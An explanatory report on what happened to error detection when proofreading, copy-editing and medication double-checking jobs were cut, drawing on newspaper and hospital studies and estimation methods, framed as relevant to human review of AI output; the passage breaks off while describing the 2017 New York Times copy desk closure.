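# What happened to error detection when dedicated checking jobs disappeared, and what it implies for human checkers of AI output

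## What dedicated checkers did and how their jobs ended

A dedicated checker is a person whose main job is to find errors in someone else's work. Newspapers employed proofreaders and copy editors, telephone companies employed supervisors who listened in on operators, and offices that kept records on punched cards employed verifiers, who keyed each card a second time. Most of these jobs have since shrunk or disappeared. Their history matters again because organisations now pay people to check what AI systems write, code or diagnose, and have to decide how long to keep them.

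*Newspaper Editing* (Hyde, 1915), a manual for desk staff, shows how the work fitted together by following a made-up but typical story through an American afternoon paper. A reporter interviewed the mayor and wrote about 800 words. The city editor, who directed the reporters, glanced at the story and sent it to the copy desk with orders to cut it to 500. There a copyreader (an older American term for a newspaper copy editor) corrected a misspelling, fixed some grammar, looked up a person's initials in the telephone directory and toned down an overenthusiastic paragraph. In the composing room, three operators retyped the whole story on Linotype machines, which cast each line of type as a single piece of metal. A printer then made a trial print, called a proof. A proofreader read it aloud while an assistant followed in the manuscript, and the marked proof went back to the operators, who reset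 the faulty lines. The proofreader then read a fresh proof, because changing even one letter meant recasting the entire line, and the operator could easily make a new mistake elsewhere in it.

Each of these people could catch errors that the others could not. If Robbins misheard a figure, the copyreader might query it if it looked absurd, but a plausible wrong figure would pass every later stage because only Robbins had been in the room with the mayor. If Robbins got someone's initials wrong, the copyreader could find the error with the directory, but the proofreader could not, because the manuscript and proof would match. If a Linotype operator dropped a line, the copyreader could not catch it, because the manuscript had already left the copy desk. The news editor and the managing editor also received proofs and might have noticed a garbled sentence. But Hyde lists slips that even careful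 readers miss, such as an added word that barely changes the sense, or a word replaced by another of similar length and meaning. Someone reading without the manuscript has almost no way of detecting those.

Robbins could reread his own story, but that is a self-check, a check by the person who produced the work. The city editor saw the copy, but he was a manager, whose job was to hand out assignments and run the staff. Managers tend to be more interested in error rates than in individual errors. Andrew Alexander, a former Washington bureau chief for Cox Newspapers, told the Columbia Journalism Review that he tracked his staff's errors and corrections and used the results in setting annual raises. An auditor here means someone who samples finished work to estimate how often it goes wrong, and most of the faulty items outside the sample still reach their users. A dedicated checker handles each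 item before it reaches its users and can change or stop it.

Checking was a dedicated checker's main job, but not always the only one. Hyde's copyreader also wrote headlines and cut copy, so even a full copy desk spent only part of its time looking for mistakes.

### Proofreaders and copy editors

Proofreaders and copy editors do different jobs, though people outside publishing often use the two titles interchangeably. A proofreader checks that the proof matches the copy, meaning the text as the editors approved it, while a copy editor looks for problems in the copy itself. *Proofreading versus Copyediting* (2015), a post on CMOS Shop Talk, the blog of *The Chicago Manual of Style*, assigns copy editors the grammar, logic, structure, accuracy and consistency of a text, and proofreaders the more mechanical task of confirming that the typesetting is faithful to it. Hyde told proofreaders to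 follow the copy in every case, apart from house rules on style and spelling, and not to correct a proof at all unless they had the copy beside them. They did have a mark for asking whether something was right.

UC San Diego Extended Studies' *What is copyediting and how does it differ from proofreading* gives an example sentence about an accountant and a tax deadline that contains a misspelling, "estension", and a wrong date. The proofreader must fix the spelling and may correct the date if he or she happens to know the right one, but nobody can blame a proofreader who leaves the date unchanged.

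The difference also affects how much harm a checker can do, because a proofreader has a correct text to check against, while a copy editor has to rely on judgment, which can be wrong. Philip Foisie, the foreign editor of *The Washington Post*, discussed this problem in *Copyreading* (Foisie, 1966), a confidential memo to his superiors. He called copyreading a "vital second check" on accuracy, libel and clarity, and complained that the paper's editors distrusted it because they thought it introduced more errors than it removed. He replied that they had seen only bad copyreading, in which bored staff skipped the routine checks and tinkered with the substance. A skilled copyreader, he wrote, also knows what to leave alone, and consults the writer before making a change that might affect the facts. The memo is good evidence that the dispute existed, but it is weak evidence of who was right because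 Foisie gave no count of the errors copyreaders introduced or removed.

CIEP, the British editors' institute, thinks it unwise for one person to both copy-edit and proofread a document. According to its *What is the difference between copyediting and proofreading?*, someone who has copy-edited a document more easily misses the kind of mistake a proofreader would catch.

### Four ways a checking job ends

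"The checkers left" can describe very different events, and what one should expect to happen to errors depends on which of them took place.

- The employer cuts the job and assigns the check to nobody. Newspapers lost their proofreaders this way after desktop publishing replaced the Linotype, by Craig Silverman's account in the Columbia Journalism Review.
- The check goes back to the author. Some newspapers that cut copy editors have left copy-editing to their reporters, as Poynter, a journalism institute, noted in summarising an article by Natascia Lypny.
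- A machine takes over the check. In Swedish breast screening, software has replaced some of the readings that a second radiologist used to make.
- The process changes so that the errors stop arising. Once writers submitted manuscripts on disk, typesetters no longer had to key them again, and fewer errors got into the first proof, according to the Bay Area Editors' Forum's *Editorial Services Guide*.

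Real cases usually mix these. The loss of newspaper proofreaders, for example, was harmless for typesetting errors but potentially harmful for mistakes in the writers' copy. Once a reporter's own keystrokes went straight onto the page, no Linotype operator could drop a line, so a good part of the errors proofreaders had looked for disappeared before their jobs did. But Silverman quotes Allan Siegal, a former standards editor of *The New York Times*, on the "incidental discoveries" by which proofreaders saved writers' reputations. These were presumably mistakes in the copy itself, which the new machines did not prevent. Only the copy editors were left to catch them, and some of these editors also had to lay out pages.

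The shorter process also left fewer chances to notice errors. The Bay Area Editors' Forum points out that when several stages are combined, errors that editors would once have corrected in a draft or an early proof surface only shortly before publication, when there is less chance of fixing them all. It adds that people can wrongly assume a cleanly printed manuscript is also free of errors.

Poynter (2017) reported that *The New York Times* planned to dismantle its separate copy desk of more than 100 people in 2017. Some would move into a "strong editor" job that combined assigning stories with copy-editing them, and the rest would leave through buyouts and layoffs. In a protest letter that Poynter (2017) published, the copy editors said that 50 to 55 editors would remain. Some of the checking would therefore stop, and some would pass to people who had helped to shape the story they were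 checking.

Foisie had already considered that second arrangement in 1966. He accepted that one person could edit and copyread the same story, but thought that person would usually have to go through it twice, because the two tasks call for different frames of mind. He also thought that something would be lost however careful the person was, because people are reluctant to catch their own errors. He ruled out copyreading by anyone who had written or rewritten the story.

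### What else checkers supplied

When a checker marks an error, the person who made it can find out about it. In Hyde's composing room, the marked proof went back to the operators who had set the lines, so they saw their mistakes while they could still remember making them. Foisie's rule of checking back with the writer had a similar effect at the copy desk, because a reporter who has to answer a query learns what was wrong with the sentence. A checker who silently fixes the text gives the writer no such feedback. Much of the fixing at a busy paper must have been silent, since Hyde's copyreader edited several stories at once, page by page, near press time.

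Checkers also left records. Hyde's head copyreader logged each story's subject, length, reporter, headline size and time, and the copy cutter, who divided manuscripts among the Linotype operators, also kept a log. An office could use these logs to trace who had handled a bad line. O*NET OnLine, a US government-sponsored database of occupations, still lists correcting or recording omissions and inconsistencies as a task in its entry *Proofreaders and Copy Markers*. An employer who removes the checker may also lose the checker's records, and then has less evidence for judging whether errors have increased.

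The case for checking as a training ground is more uneven. In Britain, where copy editors are called sub-editors, the Times Higher Education opinion piece *Students armed with sub-editing skills are given tools for life* argued that so many editors had risen from the subs' desk that abolishing it would hurt journalism much as the sale of school playing fields hurt team sports. That may well be true of the British national papers, but Foisie's *Post* used its copy desk as a dumping ground for misfits and for men waiting for an opening elsewhere. Proofreading could also come late in a career. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Outlook in Printing Occupations* (1953) describes skilled typesetters who moved into it when they could no longer set type fast enough. They brought long experience to proofreading but were not being trained for later work.

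Checkers also took the blame for errors. Hyde wrote that when a libel or a blunder reached print, the paper usually held the copyreader responsible, not the reporter who had written it. Foisie wanted the same rule at the *Post*. He told his superiors that after the next billion-dollar error, they should go after the copyreader who had let it through.

### How many jobs went

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts proofreaders together with "copy markers" and excludes people whose main duty is editing copy. Its *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* put the number of these jobs at 27,800, its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* at 18,070, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* at 5,490. The salary website Wagedex, in *Proofreaders and Copy Markers Salary*, reproduces the bureau's May 2025 figure of 4,580, a fall of more than 80% in 25 years.

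| Date | Proofreaders employed in the US | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | about 5,000 | printing trades |
| mid-1950 | about 6,000 to 6,250 | printing trades |
| 2000 | 27,800 | all industries |
| May 2005 | 18,070 | all industries |
| May 2023 | 5,490 | all industries |
| May 2025 | 4,580 | all industries |

The two oldest figures come from the Bureau's postwar handbook, which forecast slow growth and a good chance that proofreaders would keep their jobs indefinitely. These figures are not directly comparable with the later ones, because by 2005 the count included 2,830 proofreaders at banks and 1,240 at colleges and universities, whom a survey of printing trades would have missed. Counting only publishers and printers allows a rough comparison. Together they employed about 6,460 proofreaders in 2005, close to the estimate for 1950, and about 1,600 in 2023. If the categories are roughly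 alike, the trade was about as large in 2005 as in 1950, then lost three-quarters of its jobs in 18 years. American output of printed matter was presumably much larger by 2005, so the number of proofreaders per page had probably fallen long before total employment did.

These counts also leave out the self-employed, so if a publisher dismissed a proofreader and then hired them back as a freelancer, the counts show a lost job even though the checking continued.

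The best-known counts of newspaper copy editors come from the annual newsroom survey of the American Society of News Editors. Poynter reports that the number fell by nearly half, from 10,676 in 2002 to 5,675 in 2012, while reporting jobs fell by 26 per cent and supervisory jobs by 24 per cent. The category included layout editors and online producers, so the figures do not cover only people who checked copy. Newspaper chains were also moving some copy-editing to off-site centres that served several papers. The society tried and failed to count the staff there, which was one reason it stopped estimating total newsroom employment in 2016 (Poynter, 2016).

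Medical transcriptionists type up doctors' dictated notes and correct mistakes as they go. Checking is only part of their job, but their numbers have also fallen. FRED's *Employed full time*, a federal data series, shows 43,000 women working full time as transcriptionists in 2011 and 18,000 in 2017. The series excludes men and part-time workers, and it varies so much from year to year (29,000 in 2012, then 33,000) that only its general direction is reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment in the occupation to fall a further 4 per cent between 2025 and 2035.

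All of these figures are counts of jobs, and a job can continue after the checking stops. The *Post* had a staffed copy desk in 1966 when Foisie told its editors that the paper was not being copyread. He wrote that many of the routine checks had lapsed and that the desk often did little more than mark instructions for the printer.

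## How to tell whether errors rose after a checker left

Job counts show when checkers left, but not what happened to the mistakes they used to catch. Finding that out means separating errors made (all the mistakes in a piece of work before anyone checks it), errors found (those that a check catches) and escaped errors (those still present when the work reaches its user). Only escaped errors harm the reader or the patient, but organisations usually have records only of the errors they found.

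Suppose an author makes N errors, rereads the work and catches a share d1 of them. An editor then catches a share d2 of whatever the author missed. The number that get through is

escaped errors = N(1 − d1)(1 − d2)

Here d1 is the author's detection rate, the share of the errors present that the author finds. The editor's conditional detection rate, d2, is the share of the errors missed by the author that the editor then finds.

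Suppose an author makes 100 errors and catches 50 of them. The editor catches 40 of the remaining 50, so 10 are published. If the publisher dismisses the editor and nothing else changes, 50 are published, five times as many. But the number of errors found drops from 90 to 50, and if the office logged only the editor's corrections, the logged number drops from 40 to zero. A manager who relied on the log might conclude that the work had improved.

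Other things may well change too. The author might reread more carefully once nobody else will, or new software might prevent some of the errors. To hold escaped errors at 10 without the editor, the author would have to catch 90% of the errors instead of 50%, make only 20 errors while still catching 50%, or combine the two, for instance by making 40 errors and catching 75%.

The formula also assumes that the editor fixes every error found and adds no new ones, which Foisie's superiors at the *Post* doubted. If a text starts with 50 errors, an editor who removes 40 and introduces 5 leaves 15, not 10.

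### When both checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two editors read the same text, which contains 100 errors, and each finds 80% of them. The first editor misses 20. If the second editor's misses are unrelated to the first's, the second finds 80% of those 20, and 4 errors remain. If the second editor finds only half of those 20, 10 remain.

In the case where 10 errors escape, the second editor still finds 80, but the first editor had already found 70 of those, so only 10 are new. An employer who tested the editors separately would score each at 80% either way, and could not tell from those scores how many errors get past both. The number could be anywhere from 0, if the second editor finds everything the first missed, to 20, if both miss the same errors.

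Dismissing one of two checkers also does less harm if both tend to miss the same errors. With only one editor left, 20 errors escape. That is 16 more than before if the editors' misses were unrelated, but only 10 more if the second editor had been catching half of what the first missed.

An independent check therefore has to meet two conditions. The checker must not see the first person's answer, and the checker's misses must be unrelated to the first person's misses. An office can arrange for the checker not to see the answer, but it has much less control over which errors people miss, because some errors are hard for everyone. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, points out that most readers will spot "adn" or "hte" far more easily than a misspelling in the long German title of a mathematics journal, or a wrong cross-reference to an equation. The first reading removes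 mostly easy errors, so the second reader faces a harder mixture, and the third a harder one still. (AI models can have blind spots in common too, which matters if one of them checks another's work.)

If a reader had the same 90% chance of catching each error on every reading, four readings would leave about 1 error in 10,000. Tierney calculated that about 22 times as many could remain if the chance averages 90% but varies from error to error. That figure depends heavily on how much the chance varies. Tierney's table gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, but the parameters listed beside it correspond to about 10. With a standard deviation of 5 points, about 3 times as many errors would remain as the simple estimate predicts, which is still a serious underestimate for anyone deciding when to stop checking.

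### Estimating the errors nobody found

The formula requires N, which includes errors that nobody has found. "Probabilities in Proofreading", a 1976 note by the mathematician George Pólya, shows how to estimate N from the overlap between the errors two readers find.

Suppose one reader finds 30 errors in a text, another finds 24, and 20 of those errors were found by both. The first reader found 20 of the 24 errors that the second found, or five-sixths. If the first reader is equally good at finding the errors the second missed, then 30 is five-sixths of the total, and the text contains 36 errors. Together the readers found 34 different errors (30 + 24 − 20), so about 2 remain undetected.

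Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* gives the general argument. If the text has M errors and the readers find them with probabilities p and q, one reader should find about A = pM errors and the other about B = qM. If they work independently, they should have about C = pqM in common. Multiplying A by B and dividing by C makes p and q cancel, which leaves

total errors ≈ AB/C

unseen errors ≈ (A − C)(B − C)/C

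The estimate doesn't require knowing in advance how good the readers are. Demographers were already using it for births and deaths when Pólya wrote, and it appears as an exercise in William Feller's well-known probability textbook. Plus Magazine applies it to two examiners who found 32 and 23 mistakes in a text, 16 of them in common. The estimated total is 46. The examiners found 39 between them, so they both missed about 7.

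The method works badly with small numbers. If the readers in the first example had 18 errors in common instead of 20, the estimate of unseen errors would double from 2 to 4. If they had none in common, the formula would divide by zero. Klazar (2025) proved in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that, for independent readers, the estimate approaches the truth as the number of errors grows, but the guarantee is very conservative. For readers as good as those in the first example, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 10% of the true total at least 95% of the time only if the text has about 38,000 errors or more. In practice, a few dozen errors often give a reasonable estimate of the total, though the estimate of unseen errors is much less reliable.

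A tendency to miss the same errors is a worse problem, because a larger sample does not fix it. In the earlier example, two editors each found 80 errors out of 100. When their misses were unrelated, they had 64 errors in common, and Pólya's formula correctly gives 16 × 16 / 64 = 4 unseen errors. When the second editor found only half of what the first had missed, they had 70 in common, and the formula gives 10 × 10 / 70, or about 1.4, when the true number is 10. A large overlap can mean that the text is nearly clean or that both editors notice and overlook the same kinds of error, and the formula gives a low estimate in either case.

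The estimate can also be too high. A copy editor looking for factual mistakes and a proofreader looking for typesetting mistakes will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly every error.

Tierney suggests sorting errors into groups of similar difficulty and making a separate calculation for each. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, a volunteer project's plan for deciding when a page needs no more proofreading, also allows for differences in the difficulty of errors and the skill of proofreaders. Sorting helps with misspelled German titles if some reader catches a few of them, but not with a kind of error that no reader ever catches, such as the plausible wrong figure that Hyde's reporter might have brought back from the mayor's office.

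### Why published corrections are a poor measure

Few newspapers have ever had two people read the same pages separately and compare the errors they found. They do have archives of published corrections, notices in which a publisher admits an error. But many errors never lead to a correction, because someone first has to notice the error, report it and persuade the paper to admit it.

Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, tried to measure how many flawed newspaper stories go uncorrected. According to Slate, researchers collected 3,600 locally written stories from ten American daily newspapers and asked one source for each story to check it for factual errors. About 69% replied and reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9%. The best of the ten papers corrected 4.2% of its flawed stories.

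This result is easy to misreport because 1.9% is the share of flawed stories that were corrected, while Maier's title says that corrections represent two per cent of factual errors. The flawed stories contained more than two errors each on average, so if each correction dealt with a single error, the newspapers corrected about 0.9% of the errors.

The sources also decided what counted as an error, and Maier accepted their judgment. Reporters might have disagreed. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reviews earlier research in which reporters often insisted that the stories their sources had faulted were accurate, and in which sources were easier on reporters they knew personally. But such disagreements probably don't explain the low correction rate. Even if half of the 1,220 stories had been right, the papers would have corrected fewer than 4% of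 the rest. Sources must also have missed some errors, since people can usually judge only the parts of a story they know about.

Most of the errors were small, such as a wrong job title or age, and an editor might reasonably decide not to print a correction for some of them. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that only about one source in ten told the newspaper about the errors. Even among the 130 stories whose sources said they had complained, the newspapers corrected only four.

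Correction counts from before and after a checker left can be compared even if few errors get corrected, as long as the share corrected stays the same, but that share can change a lot. Nieman Reports relates that after National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Its journalists were presumably not making twenty times as many errors. *The New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, and Slate attributes the increase to the paper's efforts to collect complaints by email and a free telephone line.

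Staff cuts could instead lower the correction count, since handling complaints takes staff time. *The Washington Post* once found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some of them years old. If a newspaper dismissed its copy editors and let through twice as many flawed stories, but corrected 1% of them instead of 2%, its correction count would not change. Any comparison of corrections before and after a newspaper outsourced its editing therefore calls for caution.

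A newspaper could get much better evidence by surveying its sources about errors in its stories, in the same way before and after it cut the copy desk. Mitchell Charnley used this kind of survey in 1936, and other researchers have repeated it many times. Porlezza and colleagues used it to compare countries and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 48% of American ones. The method depends on sources responding, and only 15% of the Italian sources did, so the researchers treated their Italian results as exploratory. When Maier wrote for Nieman Reports, researchers had not yet measured how newsroom cuts affected accuracy.

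### Comparing work with and without the checker

Researchers have studied this problem more directly in hospitals than at newspapers. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and researchers have compared this with having one nurse check it.

A before-and-after count is the easiest comparison to make, and usually the weakest. A cancer centre in Singapore stopped requiring double-checks after the procedure had turned into a ritual. Its incident reports showed six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. The second check may have been useless, or people may have reported fewer of the errors that occurred. Incident reports, like published corrections, include only errors that someone noticed and chose to report, and a second nurse is one of the people most likely to notice. With such small numbers, the fall could also be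 chance. The count is more useful if someone counts errors the same way throughout and also follows a similar workplace that kept its checkers, because a change that affects both places cannot be due to the checkers leaving.

A side-by-side comparison uses checked and unchecked work from the same period. In a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared their observations with the patients' charts, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked. This measured escaped errors without relying on anyone at the hospital to report them.

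The researchers also recorded what kind of check the nurses had made. Hospital policy called for an independent check, in which the second nurse works through the order and the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second some of the information to be checked, such as the name of the drug or the dose. Of the 3,563 doses for which the hospital required a double-check, 3,296 got a primed check and only 36 got an independent one. The other 231 got an incomplete check or none. Errors occurred in 72 of every 100 double-checked administrations and 71 of every 100 others. (The researchers counted departures from hospital procedure as errors, which helps to explain why the rates are so high.)

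So a primed check seems to catch very little of what the first nurse missed. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review that discusses these results, explains that such checks tend to confirm what the first nurse already expects. The Sydney evidence is inconclusive because the group without a full double-check was small. After adjustment for differences between the nurses, patients and wards, the results were compatible with double-checking reducing the odds of an error by about a third or raising them by about a fifth. There were also only 36 independent checks, too few to tell much about how well they work.

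*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, found that nurses made primed checks because they lacked the time and staff for independent ones. Some also thought it pointless to repeat the whole procedure for a familiar patient and drug. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A hospital that counts signatures would record a second check in such a case, even though d2 might be close to zero.

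The main weakness of side-by-side comparisons is that checked and unchecked work may differ in other ways. The Sydney nurses could choose whether to double-check 1,577 of the doses, mostly lower-risk ones, and they double-checked 416. Errors occurred in 29 of every 100 double-checked doses, compared with 37 of every 100 single-checked ones. A second check may work when a nurse asks for it because of a real doubt. But nurses were more likely to ask for one when they were not multitasking, and they may have made fewer errors then anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and a dozen other factors, but could not adjust for factors they had not recorded.

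Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide which work gets the second check. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarises a simulation in which Douglass and colleagues assigned pairs of nurses to single-check or double-check medicines. The double-checkers identified more errors, though they still missed many. Four of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check double-checked anyway, which probably made double-checking look less useful than it was.

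Douglass and colleagues had also planted the errors themselves, a technique called seeding. Because the number of planted errors is known, seeding measures a detection rate directly. It can also replace Pólya's second reader. If a checker finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 16 real ones, there were probably about 20 real ones, provided they were as easy to find as the planted ones.

In a larger 2026 trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked through simulations with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked independently, in random order. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs found 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had performed as well as a nurse working alone, and their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have found about 89%. Independent checking therefore cut missed errors by about a third, rather than the two-thirds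 expected under those assumptions.

Shared errors may explain some of that gap, but part of it came from nurses making less effort. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article by the trial's researchers in Hospital + Healthcare, reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than alone. In the formula, adding a second checker lowered d1, so removing one might raise it. The benefit of pairing also depended on experience. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Less experienced nurses found 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. The average for all nurses would therefore be a poor guide to a ward staffed mostly by new ones.

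Seeding many errors can make checkers look better than they are in ordinary work, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated radar screen for three hours and detected 46% of the targets when 10 appeared each hour, but 88% when 40 did. In another experiment, people checking dial settings caught about 81% of the errors when fewer than 2% of the settings were wrong, and about 97% when nearly 18% were. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, and people who know they are in a simulation may concentrate harder.

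The best evidence would come from randomly assigning real work to different checking arrangements and counting the errors that get missed, as researchers have done in mammography. There is hardly any such evidence for medication checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, rated only three as good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses double-checked as required. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

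Researchers in England are preparing to test what happens when hospitals remove the second check. A five-year programme described by NIHR (2025), which funds health research in England, includes a trial in which groups of staff move to single-checking at different times, so those still waiting serve as the comparison. A smaller study will first test whether the change and the measurements are practical. ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies, lists it as running for 12 months in six clinical services across three hospital trusts, with researchers shadowing nurses as they give medicines. The full programme is meant to show whether less double-checking saves money without harming more patients. Harm will probably be much harder to measure than errors, since most medication errors do not injure anyone. None of the 13 studies in the earlier review looked at whether double-checking affected harm.

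## Checkers cut: newspaper proofreaders and copy editors

Newspapers lost their checkers in two waves. Proofreaders went first, as electronic typesetting ended the retyping of copy. From the mid-1990s, publishers merged their copy desks with other desks, shrank them, outsourced them or closed them. Nobody ran anything like the hospital trials on either change, and few newsrooms had measured how well the old arrangement worked. Craig Silverman complained in the Columbia Journalism Review that car makers define and measure quality, while newsrooms had kept much the same process for decades without doing either. The evidence therefore consists of a few small studies, some counts of published corrections and a lot of testimony from editors, many of whom had jobs at stake.

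### The end of retyping

Managers at the Los Angeles Times started looking into newsroom computers in 1974. One attraction, according to Locke's *Telecommunication in the News Industry*, was that nobody would have to retype stories. Retyping introduced errors that cost thousands of dollars to proofread and correct, and editors spent many hours waiting for new type. The paper abandoned one attempt to have a system built, then bought one in 1981, and its writers and editors took over typesetting.

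Once the retyping stopped, proofreaders had fewer errors to catch. *Effect of Electronic Editing on Error Rate of Newspaper* (1979), a Journalism Quarterly study of a North Carolina newspaper, is consistent with this. It reports fewer errors in spelling, punctuation, sentence construction, hyphenation and typography with a fully integrated electronic editing system than without one.

Silverman nonetheless thought that the loss of proofreaders had lowered quality, and both claims can be true. Suppose a story reaches the typesetter with 20 of the writer's errors, and the typesetter adds 30 more. A proofreader catches 27 of the typesetter's errors and also notices 4 of the writer's, so the paper prints 3 typesetting errors and 16 of the writer's, or 19 in total. With electronic editing, the typesetter's errors never arise, but nobody catches the 4 writer's errors that the proofreader would have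 noticed, so the paper prints 20, only one more than before. A count of typesetting errors alone would show a fall from 3 to 0, while a count of the writer's errors alone would show a rise from 16 to 20.

The 1979 study mostly counted errors that retyping can cause. It provides some evidence that ending the retyping helped, but almost none about errors such as wrong dates or misattributed quotations, which a proofreader might once have queried. It also cannot separate the effect of ending retyping from the effects of other changes that came with the new equipment. For instance, an editor working on a screen can recast a clumsy sentence without squeezing pencil marks between typed lines, which may be why sentence construction improved. The study also covered only one newspaper, so its findings may not apply to others.

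The early terminals also created some errors. Time's *The Press* described one with 47 more keys than a standard typewriter, including a "kill" button that erased a story from the computer's memory. So many stories vanished that the newspaper had to modify the machines.

### Copy desks shrink

By the early 1990s, computers had also given many copy editors a second job, laying out pages on screen, and they warned that they could not do both jobs to the same standard. John Russial, a journalism professor and former newspaperman, recalls in an article for Poynter that a few regional papers, including the Wichita Eagle and the Minneapolis Star Tribune, broke up their copy desks in the mid-1990s and moved the editors onto reporting or production teams. The papers hoped that copy editors would learn more about the subjects they edited and quarrel less with reporters, and that reporters would edit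 their own work better.

Relations improved somewhat, but too many mistakes appeared in print, headlines got worse, and some of the papers soon began rebuilding their desks. Russial gives no error counts and had argued against the experiment since the 1990s, so readers might discount his opinion of it. The rebuilding is harder to discount, because managers who had reorganised a newsroom partly to save money would not have reversed the change lightly.

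The cuts of the following decade were much larger, and newspapers were also losing advertising, pages and reporters. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Copy Editing Equation* (2009) reports that Andrew Alexander, by then the ombudsman of The Washington Post, headlined a 2009 column "Fewer Copy Editors, More Errors", and that Manning Pynn of the Orlando Sentinel had reached the same conclusion two years earlier. For *The Quality-Control Quandary*, Stepp (2009) visited the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, where published corrections had fallen, and interviewed editors at The Washington Post and the Baltimore Sun.

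| Newspaper | Copy editors | Evidence on errors | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | about 75 in early 2005, 43 in mid-2008 | ombudsman reported more errors | more online copy to edit |
| Orlando Sentinel | cuts in June 2007, number not given | public editor reported more factual errors | many experienced staff left at once |
| Baltimore Sun | about 54, falling to 34 by January 2009 | head of the desk noticed more minor factual errors | nearly a third less space for news |
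| St. Louis Post-Dispatch | more than 40, falling to about 21 | corrections fell from over 800 a year to 546 | less copy, new verification rules |

The Post-Dispatch is the only one of the four with figures for several years. An editor there tracked every published correction. The annual total stayed in the 800s from 2002 to 2005, then fell to 771, 636 and, in 2008, 546. The paper lost about half its copy editors over roughly the same period, and the copy editors would not have predicted that corrections would fall.

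He attributed part of the fall to the paper's shrinking size. It had lost some 40 pages a week, and its news staff had gone from about 340 to about 210 in five years. In 2006 the paper had also adopted guidelines that told reporters, among other things, to ask people to spell their names and to recheck the spelling at the end of the interview. These rules may have led reporters to make fewer errors. The count may also have missed many errors that the paper fixed online without printing a notice. Between 40 and 50 people could post directly to the website, often without a second reader. When a sportswriter confused the names of two coaching candidates online, a reader pointed it out and the paper fixed the post within minutes.

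A copy editor could have caught two of the errors that got past the Post-Dispatch's desk. A reporter wrote that a woman had lost her right arm in a car crash, and six paragraphs later called it the left. A columnist called Missouri a Democratic state. An attentive reader could spot the first error, and anyone who follows American politics could spot the second, without seeing the writer's notes. Writers easily miss such errors in their own work because they already know what they meant.

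Reader complaints are no better a measure than corrections. iMediaEthics' *Washington Post Responds to Increasing Reader Complaints* reports that the Post received more letters about spelling and similar errors in late 2009 and early 2010, and that Alexander blamed the smaller staff and the changed duties of copy editors. He may be right, but the increase came a few months after his column had told readers to expect more errors, and people who expect errors may look for them and write in.

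Much online copy never reached a copy editor. *Copy Editing Not Great Priority for Online Stories* (Russial, 2009) reports a survey of 155 American newspapers, in which about half always copy-edited their online stories and more than 15% never did. The number of editors who remained on a desk is therefore only a rough measure of how much checking had stopped.

### Moving the desk to another building

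Some publishers kept copy editing but moved it out of the newsroom. Copy editors objected that outsiders would not know local street names and officials, and so would miss errors that a local would spot. Justin Martin and his student Ralph Martins tested this in *Outsourced credibility?* (2016), which the American Press Institute summarises. They studied all five of the seven-day newspapers that had switched to outside copy editors at the time. The Toronto Star had hired a Toronto company. The Hartford Courant, the Raleigh News & Observer, the Winston-Salem Journal and the Newport News Daily Press had handed the work to their parent companies.

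Martin and Martins counted the corrections each paper printed in the year before and the year after the switch. Corrections rose at the News & Observer, fell at the Daily Press, and did not differ at the other three.

The mix of errors hardly changed either. Across the five papers, corrections of quantities and arithmetic fell from 312 to 259, while corrections of times and dates rose from 151 to 178. If corrections occur independently, chance could easily produce the rise, and the fall is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. One difference of that size is not surprising when comparing several types of error. Layout and graphics errors increased at the Courant and the News & Observer, and time and date errors increased at the News & Observer, but the other papers did not share these changes.

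This is the best available study of what happened to newspaper errors when the checkers changed, but it is still weak. None of the five newspapers seems to have changed its corrections policy, which removes one source of distortion. But most errors never lead to a correction, so the number of published errors might have changed with little effect on the number of corrections. A newspaper that outsourced its editing to save money may also have printed fewer stories, in which case an unchanged number of corrections would mean a higher rate per story. The researchers could not randomly assign stories to in-house and outside editors, and they had no comparison group of similar newspapers that kept their copy desks, so it is hard to know how the number of corrections would have changed without outsourcing.

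Outsourcing also moved the checkers rather than abolishing them, so at all five papers someone other than the author still edited the copy before publication. The study therefore bears on whether copy editors need to sit near the reporters, but very little on what happens when they leave and nobody replaces them. Employers who cite it to justify cutting the check would be misusing it. Outsourcing and cuts to checking could, however, happen together. At one Canadian paper that J-Source describes, at least six people used to see a story on its way to print, whereas a story today may get three readers, some of them at outside "copy mills".

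### The New York Times in 2017

The largest and best-documented closure of a copy desk took place at The New York Times. Before the closure, according to the public editor's *A Hard Look at Times Editing in the Digital Era*, three editors reviewed most stories other than breaking news, and six or more might review a story meant for the front page. A "backfielder", who assigned the story and worked on its substance with the reporter, edited it first. A copy editor then checked grammar, clarity, style and anything that looked wrong. The head of the copy desk, called the slot, gave the story a quick final read.

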